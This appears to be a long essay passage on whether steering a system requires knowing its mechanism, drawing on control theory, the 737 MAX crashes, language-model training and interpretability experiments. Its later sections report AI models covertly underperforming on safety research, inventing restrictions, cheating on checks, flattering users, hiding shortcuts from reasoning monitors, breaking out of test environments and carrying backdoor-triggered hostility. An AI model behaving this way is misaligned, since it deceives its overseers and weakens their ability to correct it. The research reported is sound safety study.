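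All of this concerns what the controller contains, which may differ from what the person in charge of it knows. In the room example, the controller stores one number, while the designer who chose $k$ knows that heating warms the room. A general agent can contain a model even if its owner has none. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a regulator has a model depends partly on the observer. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But their proof also covers a doorstop, whose "beliefs" never change. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model.

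The owner of a general agent is also a kind of regulator, and the agent is the system being regulated. Wentworth's argument suggests that an owner who only ever wants one thing from the agent can manage with a few rules, like the driver, but an owner who will want many different things, in situations nobody has listed, needs something close to a full account of how the agent behaves. The owner still doesn't need to know the agent's parts. None of these theorems requires knowledge of a mechanism, and the world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is a table of what follows from what, which is the kind of knowledge Ashby's operator had about the switch.

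However, Richens and colleagues point out that when two things in the world change together, such a table may not show which causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal in that world without knowing this, but it does need to know if it has to cope with changes to the world itself. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. This is one reason why it can be harder to maintain a behaviour than to produce it in the first place.

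### What would happen if

The philosopher James Woodward, whose account Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen used for Robby, ties explanation to intervention. On his account, explaining why a car turned means saying what would have made it do something else. The test is what would happen if someone intervened to change one thing, which can differ from what correlations suggest. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding up the needle wouldn't prevent the storm.

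The well-heated room is a harder case. Its records show the heater running hard in January and idle in May, with the temperature at 20 degrees throughout. Someone who has only these records can predict tomorrow's temperature perfectly, but may conclude that the heater has no effect on it, since the temperature never varies with the setting. Switching the heater off for a minute would show them their mistake. The number $g$ describes what happens when someone changes the setting, and it can be impossible to work out from the records of a controller that works well.

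By Woodward's standard, a driver who knows what the wheel does already understands something about the car. The mechanic understands more, because he or she can answer more what-if questions, such as what would happen if the oil ran out or a belt snapped. Knowing how the parts produce the behaviour is a greater degree of the same kind of understanding, so the two sides of the debate are closer than they sound. Defenders of prediction are right that people can steer a system without knowing its parts, but steering requires predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes. The winning model in Jones's contest forecast ratings very well, but EMI could not tell from that alone what would make a listener like an artist more.

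The scale also makes it easier to describe what knowledge a controller lacks. For example, a person may know exactly what each lever does in normal use but not what it does after a hidden part fails.

### What the pilots of the 737 MAX were not told

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blames the crashes on technical design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and management failures at both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration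 (FAA).

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some critical situations. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots call this kind of adjustment trim.

PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, as saying that the flight manual and the crew's training "did not include information about MCAS". The House committee found that Boeing had removed references to MCAS and rejected the idea of an indicator light. MCAS was there for unusual situations, so in normal flight a pilot who had never heard of it could still predict what the aircraft would do. Airlines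 flew the MAX for 17 months before the first crash.

The Lion Air aircraft had a secondhand sensor that was out of calibration, and MCAS relied on that sensor alone. If the room controller's thermometer read 15 degrees too warm, the controller would cool the room to five degrees and hold it there, and it would cool harder if somebody lit a stove. Similarly, MCAS kept pushing the nose down on flight 610 while the pilots tried to bring it up.

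The same fault had appeared the day before, on the aircraft's previous flight, and that crew landed safely. The Independent reports that a third pilot, who was travelling on the flight deck, helped solve the problem. The crew used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, which applies when the trim moves without a command and includes switching off the electric motor that drives it. They didn't need to know that MCAS existed. Predictive control succeeded on that flight, and anyone who says the crash proves that pilots must know every mechanism has to account for that.

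According to KNKT's findings, as excerpted by the accident archive BAAA, the log contained no record of the checklist or of the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column and had been going continuously. Neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the next crew knew what had worked. The pilots of flight 610 faced several alerts at once, repeated activations of MCAS and a stream of calls from air traffic control. They had a switch that could have stopped the trim, but as Wiener had warned, such a switch is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it.

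KNKT concluded that the missing information made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem. The stall warning and the nose-down trim look like two separate faults, but a pilot who knew that one bad sensor could cause both would have had a reason to distrust the warning and switch off the trim. That knowledge might not have been enough, since KNKT also criticised the crew's manual flying, use of the checklist and communication, and noted that the same weaknesses had shown up earlier in training.

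Boeing also made a failed prediction, about the pilots themselves, whom its safety case relied on to deal with a malfunction. It assumed that they would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds, although its own test pilots took more than ten in a simulator, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. KNKT told the victims' families that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Timing pilots in a simulator was enough to discover this, without a theory of how their brains work. A delay of a few seconds can matter as much in an aircraft as a late reading does in the room controller.

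After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive and Boeing sent airlines a message, so the Ethiopian crew had some warning that the Indonesian crew had lacked. The rule of switching off the electric trim had saved an earlier flight, and Ethiopian investigators found that this crew did switch it off. But the conditions were different, and the crew could not move the tail by hand. After they turned the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

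People had designed MCAS for a reason and could trace what it did, so it was not opaque in the way that an evolved circuit or a large neural network is. But the House committee reports that the MAX's chief project engineer approved it without fully understanding it. The knowledge was spread around the company, as in any large project, and too little of it reached the engineer who approved the system or the pilots who had to fly with it.

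### Taking the person out of the loop

After KNKT published its findings, Boeing said it had changed MCAS so that it acts only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can always be overridden with the control column. Boeing also revised the manuals and the training. The new training gives pilots a better model of the aircraft, while most of the software changes make the old, simple model more accurate, so that a pilot who pulls back hard enough can override the system. Car designers also make cars behave more like the simple models drivers have of them. In both cases, someone has to understand the mechanism well enough to decide which simple rule it can be made to follow.

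Wentworth had made a general argument along these lines in *Letting Go II* (2018), posted as johnswentworth. Direct control, he wrote, lets people act on a system they don't understand. For example, setting up a market in which used-car sellers gain nothing by lying takes more thought than passing a law against lying, because the designer has to work out what sellers want and what buyers can check. Wentworth recommends giving up as much control as possible when designing a system because this forces the designer to think the problem through, though he doesn't claim that the designer will get it right.

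Suppose a heater's dial works backwards, so that turning it up makes the room colder. A person adjusting it by hand will notice and turn it the other way. An automatic controller won't make that correction, so its designer must know beforehand which way the dial works. A designer who replaces a person with a controller has to build in the knowledge that the person would have gained by watching. Boeing relied on its pilots to step in as a last resort, but did not give them what they needed to do so.

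When failures do no harm, a search can find the direction and size of an effect without anyone knowing them beforehand. This is why genetic algorithms look like a counterexample. Mitchell left Robby's route to the search and got a better one than her own, but Robby collided only with simulated walls. Some of what Boeing needed to learn was also available without harm, since the test pilots who took more than ten seconds to respond were in a simulator.

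## Language models: steering by training without knowing the mechanism

Developers of language models can also learn from failures that do little harm. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of existing text, then train it further to behave as they want. They can run it on millions of test requests before any customer uses it. They can rarely explain how the network arrives at an answer, and some researchers think this hardly matters for control.

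### What access to every weight allows

In November 2023, machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay called *AI is easy to control*. They estimated the risk that AI will drive humanity extinct at about 1%, which they considered worth attention but not the main danger the world faces.

Belrose and Pope's main argument contrasts networks with human minds, which parents and employers can influence only from outside, through reasons, rewards and punishments. A network's developer can change any of its weights directly. The developer doesn't have to work out which ones to change, because calculus gives the direction to adjust each weight to make a wanted reply more likely. Belrose and Pope call a network a "white box" for this reason. The term suggests that people can follow the network's workings, and some critics took it that way, but Pope has said that the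 point has almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Belrose and Pope argue that training would eliminate even a secret plot. If parts of a network were planning to kill its makers, those parts could instead be used to raise its score, so training would gradually repurpose them. They find the human brain encouraging because its innate reward system adjusts connections directly, without any understanding of what they do, and still gives nearly everyone parental instincts and sympathy for friends. Developers can also put a network in exactly the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person.

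Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, replied that he was much more pessimistic. Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain erasing it. Whether learning removes a hidden aim must therefore depend on how the system learns, and Byrnes thinks future AI may learn more as brains do. Belrose answered that the original argument applies to a very wide range of systems, as long as developers shape them by direct optimisation rather than by prompts or carrot-and-stick incentives.

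I think Byrnes has found a real gap, though it exists in today's networks too.

The calculated directions come only from the training examples. Training weakens a tendency that lowers the score on those examples, but it doesn't correct one that has no effect on the score, except through general pressures like the steady pull towards zero in the network that learned to add. Scoring never influenced 115 of Robby's numbers, and the same would be true of a tendency that appears only in circumstances missing from training. Belrose and Pope may still be right that a large plot would use up too much capacity to survive.

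Samin (2023), in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, also objected that being able to run as many experiments as one likes doesn't guarantee that every problem will show up in advance. He expected a sufficiently capable AI to tell a simulated world from the real one.

### Grown by a process nobody has to understand

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the opposite case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe AI as grown, not crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but it works whether or not anyone understands what it produces.

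Soares and Yudkowsky then extend their argument from behaviour to motives. Training favours whatever produces good scores on the training examples, and many different inner drives could produce the same scores. Those drives lead to different behaviour when the system gets options it didn't have during training. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and one result was a taste for sweetness. Once humans had a chemical industry, they satisfied that taste by inventing sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for could not easily have predicted this, and Soares and Yudkowsky think the makers of a powerful AI are in the same position.

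Pope had already objected to comparisons between evolution and training. Evolution could change only genes, so each brain had to learn most of what it knows during its lifetime, whereas training changes the network itself. That is a good reason to expect training to be more precise than evolution, but it doesn't show that training determines what a network will do in new situations.

The book's argument is strongest as a claim about assurance. A grown system may behave well, as Thompson's circuit did on its one chip, yet its makers may be unable to tell how far the good behaviour extends. Soares warned in his reply to the 2023 essay that after a fatal mistake, nobody is left to mark the answer down, retrain the model and try again. People can do this with less powerful models, so there is a record to examine.

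### What training has achieved

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was poor at following instructions. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a list of similar requests, since such lists are common in text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

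$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

so a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it had started.

People preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The trained model also followed instructions in languages other than English, though these were rare in the later training, so some of the new behaviour carried over to new conditions. The researchers needed to know which answers people liked, but not how the network produced them.

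Developers have since used related methods to make models respect limits when they work as agents, taking many steps on their own. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that OpenAI built afterwards. Its new model, GPT-6 Astra, never went beyond the permitted target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its safeguards, went beyond it in 48% of cases. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour.

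When OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, however, the new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and left known obstacles out of their reports more often.

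OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also did well in an outside test. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers 25 scenarios in which the security company Gray Swan gave models opportunities to pass a check without doing the task. Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, the lowest rate in the test, while several competitors cheated at least 10% of the time. Gray Swan still wants the rate much closer to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, a model has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if they are independent.

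These results are good evidence for predictive control. Developers measured a behaviour they disliked, changed the training and got less of it. Progress is uneven, though. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped it. The model was better at finishing complex tasks, but it was worse at staying within the limits users set and described its own work less reliably. Testing revealed these problems before release, and OpenAI then had to investigate what had caused them.

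Tests miss failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways none of the existing tests had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

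### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model's personality more intuitive, but the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

A week later, OpenAI explained the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. A model's reward combines several signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

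A small change in the mixture of training signals can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If users' ratings make up 25% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7 to 6.75. Raising their share to 30% puts the flattering reply ahead, 6.9 to 6.8, and training then repeatedly pushes the model towards flattery.

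The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, and it released the update. Users' reactions over the weekend made the problem clear. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

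OpenAI had failed to preserve a behaviour its model already had. It corrected the problem quickly, without having to find out what had changed inside the network, because it still had the old weights. But going back to them also discards an update's improvements, and it can't undo a decision that someone made on a flattering model's advice.

Anthropic used the same remedy during training in February 2026, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*. Its model Mythos Preview had begun addressing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It had also learned that adding more warnings and caveats earned more of a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the training tasks before continuing. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems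 in more than 10% of the tasks. All these repairs were to the procedure, as Samuel's and Hillis's were.

### Insecure code and sleeping pills

Training can also change behaviour in areas that the training examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 further examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were malicious or hostile to people, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates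 of up to 50% in some models.

The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own trained habits. Before publishing, they mixed their findings into a list of possible results and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. Those researchers rated the real findings as very surprising, although everyone involved knew how the training procedure worked.

Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Training on 6,000 examples of secure code did not produce the effect. Training on the same insecure code also mostly did not produce it when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. So the harm seems to have come from examples of giving flawed code to someone who didn't want it, rather than from the flaws themselves.

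A model with only two weights can show how training might spread in this way. The chance of a harmful reply is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The input $x_1$ is 1 only for requests about code, and $x_2$ is 1 for every request. At the start, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -5$, so the chance is 0.7% for any request. Training on code requests then makes harmful replies to them common, raising $s$ to 2. Both inputs are 1 in every training example, so training raises both weights equally, by 3.5. The chance of a harmful reply is now 88% for code requests and 18% for all others. GPT-4o is far more complicated, and this model doesn't show what GPT-4o's weights represent. But it shows that the direction calculated for each weight can be correct for the training examples and still have side effects on other requests.

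Training again failed to keep the model's behavior within the intended limits, this time outside the area it was trained on. Ordinary tests may not reveal such a failure. In one version of the experiment, the training replies contained insecure code only when the request included a certain tag. The finished model gave hostile answers about half the time when the tag was present and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. Even thousands of clean trials without the tag would not have shown how the model responded to requests that contained it.

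Researchers at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that only about 120 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the hostile answers from a model damaged in this way. The repair doesn't depend on an explanation, although the same team had looked inside the model and found a pattern connected with the misbehaviour.

Cheating in training can have similar side effects. Xataka reports that Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had previously let models earn rewards by cheating. In harder simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment, attack simulated infrastructure and change its own reward. Anthropic's production models did none of this in the same tests, so removing faulty tasks from training may improve safety more than the cheating alone would suggest.

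### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for problems, usually with automatic monitors. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

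According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the penalty by the wording alone would have thought it very successful.

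Here the developers failed to get the behaviour they wanted. The penalty also removed evidence they would use to find later failures, which threatened their ability to correct them. Google's researchers noticed this by going back to an old run and comparing what the model wrote with what it did. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in such talk. Developers can therefore preserve the evidence by hiding the reasoning from the scoring process, without knowing the network's mechanism, although this doesn't by itself make shortcuts rarer.

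The danger was predictable from what the penalty rewarded, and OpenAI researchers had demonstrated a similar effect in 2025. Google already has a policy against training directly on its monitors' output, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In this case, the missing knowledge was that the penalty affected the reasoning at all.

### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI had more trouble explaining a failure it reported on 4 November 2026. Its staff had noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety research, it sometimes abandoned solutions that worked, added unnecessary preparations or reported obstacles that didn't exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the findings, dates the first observation to 20 August. One researcher's project had made no progress for days, then advanced quickly with a different model.

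To test the suspicion, OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The two versions differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

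Open refusals explain little of the gap. Without them, the gap was still 5 percentage points, and it was 4.7 after the researchers also excluded cases where the written reasoning stated an intention to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning. The doubts are therefore correlated with the poor work, but this doesn't prove that they caused it, since whatever makes a task look dubious may also affect the work in other ways.

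thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes two very different readings. Soares took the finding as a sign that "you have no idea what's going on in there" and that it was time to back off. Marcus Williams, who saw no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically, offered a simpler explanation: the model treats these tasks as sketchy but doesn't openly refuse them. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits Williams's explanation well. Some of the tasks, such as training a model to evade monitoring, do look sketchy out of context. But an open refusal would have let the researchers know where they stood, whereas hidden poor work could lead them to conclude that a sound method had failed.

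OpenAI had lost some of its ability to get the behaviour it wanted in the work it does to correct its models. Its monitors had mostly missed the problem. People noticed it because they knew roughly how fast such work should go and had another model for comparison.

According to IT之家, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In at least some tests, one of the programs that assign those rewards gave higher scores for quietly reducing effort than for refusing the task or completing it in full. A separate set of training examples made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were permitted to do. OpenAI could not establish that either of these caused the gap.

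The researchers then tried an intervention that Belrose and Pope's argument would suggest. They subtracted from the finished model the change in weights that came from training on that set of examples. Astra completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. This direct use of write access worked without an explanation of the gap. But the experiment was outside the normal training process, and OpenAI did not treat it as proof of the cause. Without knowing what else the subtraction altered, a developer would have to repeat all the other tests before releasing such a model, as an engineer must after moving an evolved circuit.

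Soares's conclusion is too sweeping, because OpenAI measured the problem, traced its growth and found a change that removed it. His broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because nobody had predicted that this model would do worse work on safety research, and its predecessor's good record gave no reason to expect it.

Understanding training better might help even if the network stays opaque. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a method for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to Astra, the method might show how much the suspect reward program contributed. It would not explain why doubt about a task would lead to worse work when the model could have refused.

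## Does knowing the mechanism improve control? Experiments on language models

OpenAI removed the gap in Astra's safety work without finding out why it existed. Knowing what happens inside the network might have helped the researchers find a repair sooner or see what else the repair had changed. People can test whether such knowledge helps by letting some investigators look inside a model, denying others that access, and comparing how well each group steers the model or finds its faults. Many of the people who run these experiments study mechanisms for a living, and the results have often disappointed them.

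### Where a model keeps the Space Needle

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, a layer receives a list of numbers and outputs an altered list. These numbers, called activations, vary with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied GPT-J, a model with six billion weights in 28 layers. They used a method called causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. When the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives Seattle a probability of 92.3%. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the Space Needle, and the probability falls to 0.1%. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time. If Seattle comes back, those activations must carry information about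 it. The score for a group of layers is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}},$$

so layers that bring Seattle back to 50% would score about 0.54.

The inventors of causal tracing used it to choose a layer for ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by changing the weights in one layer. ROME can, for example, make a model output that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Hase and colleagues tested on 652 facts whether edits work best in the layers where tracing indicates the fact is stored, and found no such pattern. The correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13 at ROME's usual layer and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

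ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer the researchers tried except the last, so this test alone left little for tracing to predict. But they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and using other editing methods. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than about three percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so that an edit in one place can override what the model stored in another.

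Tracing did help in a different way, by drawing attention to the last word of the subject. ROME works better on average when it acts on that word. The experiment also covered only short English statements and fairly small models.

A successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found the right place in the model, either. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studies a model with 1,024 attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted those activations in the "true" direction. The model's answers became more truthful, and shifting 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

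Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best change for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as training the whole model. Out of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own. People can therefore change a behaviour without knowing where it comes from, and can wrongly take their success as evidence that they do know.

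### Prompts against directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) went beyond the narrow targets of facts and truthfulness, comparing about a dozen methods on 500 concepts in two small models from Google's Gemma family.

Several of these methods steer a model by adding a direction to its activations. If $h$ is the list of numbers at some layer, the researchers replace it with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is a list of the same length that represents the concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The difference-in-means method finds a $w$ for the Golden Gate Bridge by averaging the activations over texts about the bridge and subtracting the average over other texts.

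A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without being given a list of concepts to look for. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct those activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

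AxBench has two tasks. In the detection task, a method scores passages by how strongly they express a concept. Some passages are traps that use a related word in another sense. The result is the chance that a passage with the concept outscores one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. In the steering task, the model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work the concept into its answer. Another language model awards up to two points each for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and writing fluently ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

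$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer that rambles about the bridge and ignores the instruction scores nothing.

These are the average results:

| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT: a trained change to activations | – | 0.741 |
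| Further training of all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA: a small trained addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: one direction, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was easily the best method for steering, and its lead was wider on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to about 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. Difference in means steered badly but was the best method for detection. The difference between the two tasks is even clearer in the two autoencoder rows, where choosing a feature by how well it recognised the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

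Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that the comparison can seem unfair because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. But anyone who uses such a model benefits from that training, and can control the model with words without knowing how this works.

### What turns a feature on and what it does

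Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found one reason why the autoencoder did so badly. A feature can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. For example, one feature responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no useful effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature never scored on the researchers' test for responding to particular words, but turning it up made the model bring hair into the story in fluent sentences. Features that detect things were most common in early layers, features that drive the output were most common in late layers, and few features did both.

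The researchers measured a feature's effect by turning it up once and checking whether the expected words became more likely. They kept only the features with a strong effect. On AxBench's larger model, the average steering score rose to 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original AxBench results. The selection accounts for only part of the gain, since their own scores without it were already 0.293 and 0.387. It also drops concepts whose features steer poorly, so it doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts.

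Even so, a better account of features' effects led to better control. The original labels recorded what activates a feature. By Woodward's standard, they explain little because they leave out what would happen if someone increased the feature's activation.

The same gap affects the result in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 90 autoencoders and tested whether the more interpretable ones steer better. The rank correlation was about 0.3, which means that in a random pair the more interpretable autoencoder was also the better one for steering about 65% of the time. Among the features with the largest effect on the output, the association vanished. But the researchers counted a feature as interpretable if a language model could use its label to predict which texts would activate it. The result shows that knowing which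 texts activate a feature is a poor guide to its usefulness, but does not settle whether knowing the feature's effects would be a better guide.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched features to the tags that users had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For several sites, steering with these features came close to LoRA but not to prompting. They still call this kind of steering "*controlled* damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, where it can confirm that a label is right.

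### Learning from how prompts work

Studying how prompting works produced the clearest case of knowledge leading to better steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran them through the model with and without that prompt. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to find what the prompt changes at each word. The prompt changed the activations a great deal at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas the usual steering methods add the same amount at every word.

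Heyman and Vandeputte therefore replaced the constant push with

$$h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; h\cdot w + b).$$

Here $z$ is the direction, and $\lambda$ is the strength at each word, calculated from the activations there. The researchers based the form of the formula on what they had learned, but relied on training to set the values of $z$, $w$ and $b$. The resulting models beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. For some behaviours, the method worked better when the models were trained only to give the right answers, and not to match the activations produced by a prompt.

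*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to misuse. Heyman and Vandeputte's method put concepts into answers more strongly than prompting did. But every method that acts on activations and had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether interventions built with English examples still worked when the smaller model was given instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its benefit, Heyman and Vandeputte's method kept 92%, and difference in means kept 46%. The answers usually still included the concept but followed instructions less well.

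When the change in conditions is a hostile user, a prompt can be the weaker control. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained interventions on a model's activations to suppress a concept. These held up against prompts designed to override a written instruction, while ordinary prompting did not. Users can contradict an instruction in their own prompts, but they have no such direct way to counter a change to the activations.

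### Finding what a model hides

To steer a model, its owner has to know what to ask for. Knowing the mechanism might matter more when the model has a fault that nobody has thought of, or one that it has learned to hide.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model that rates answers during training, even by exploiting its errors. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team failed; it could only exchange messages with the model.

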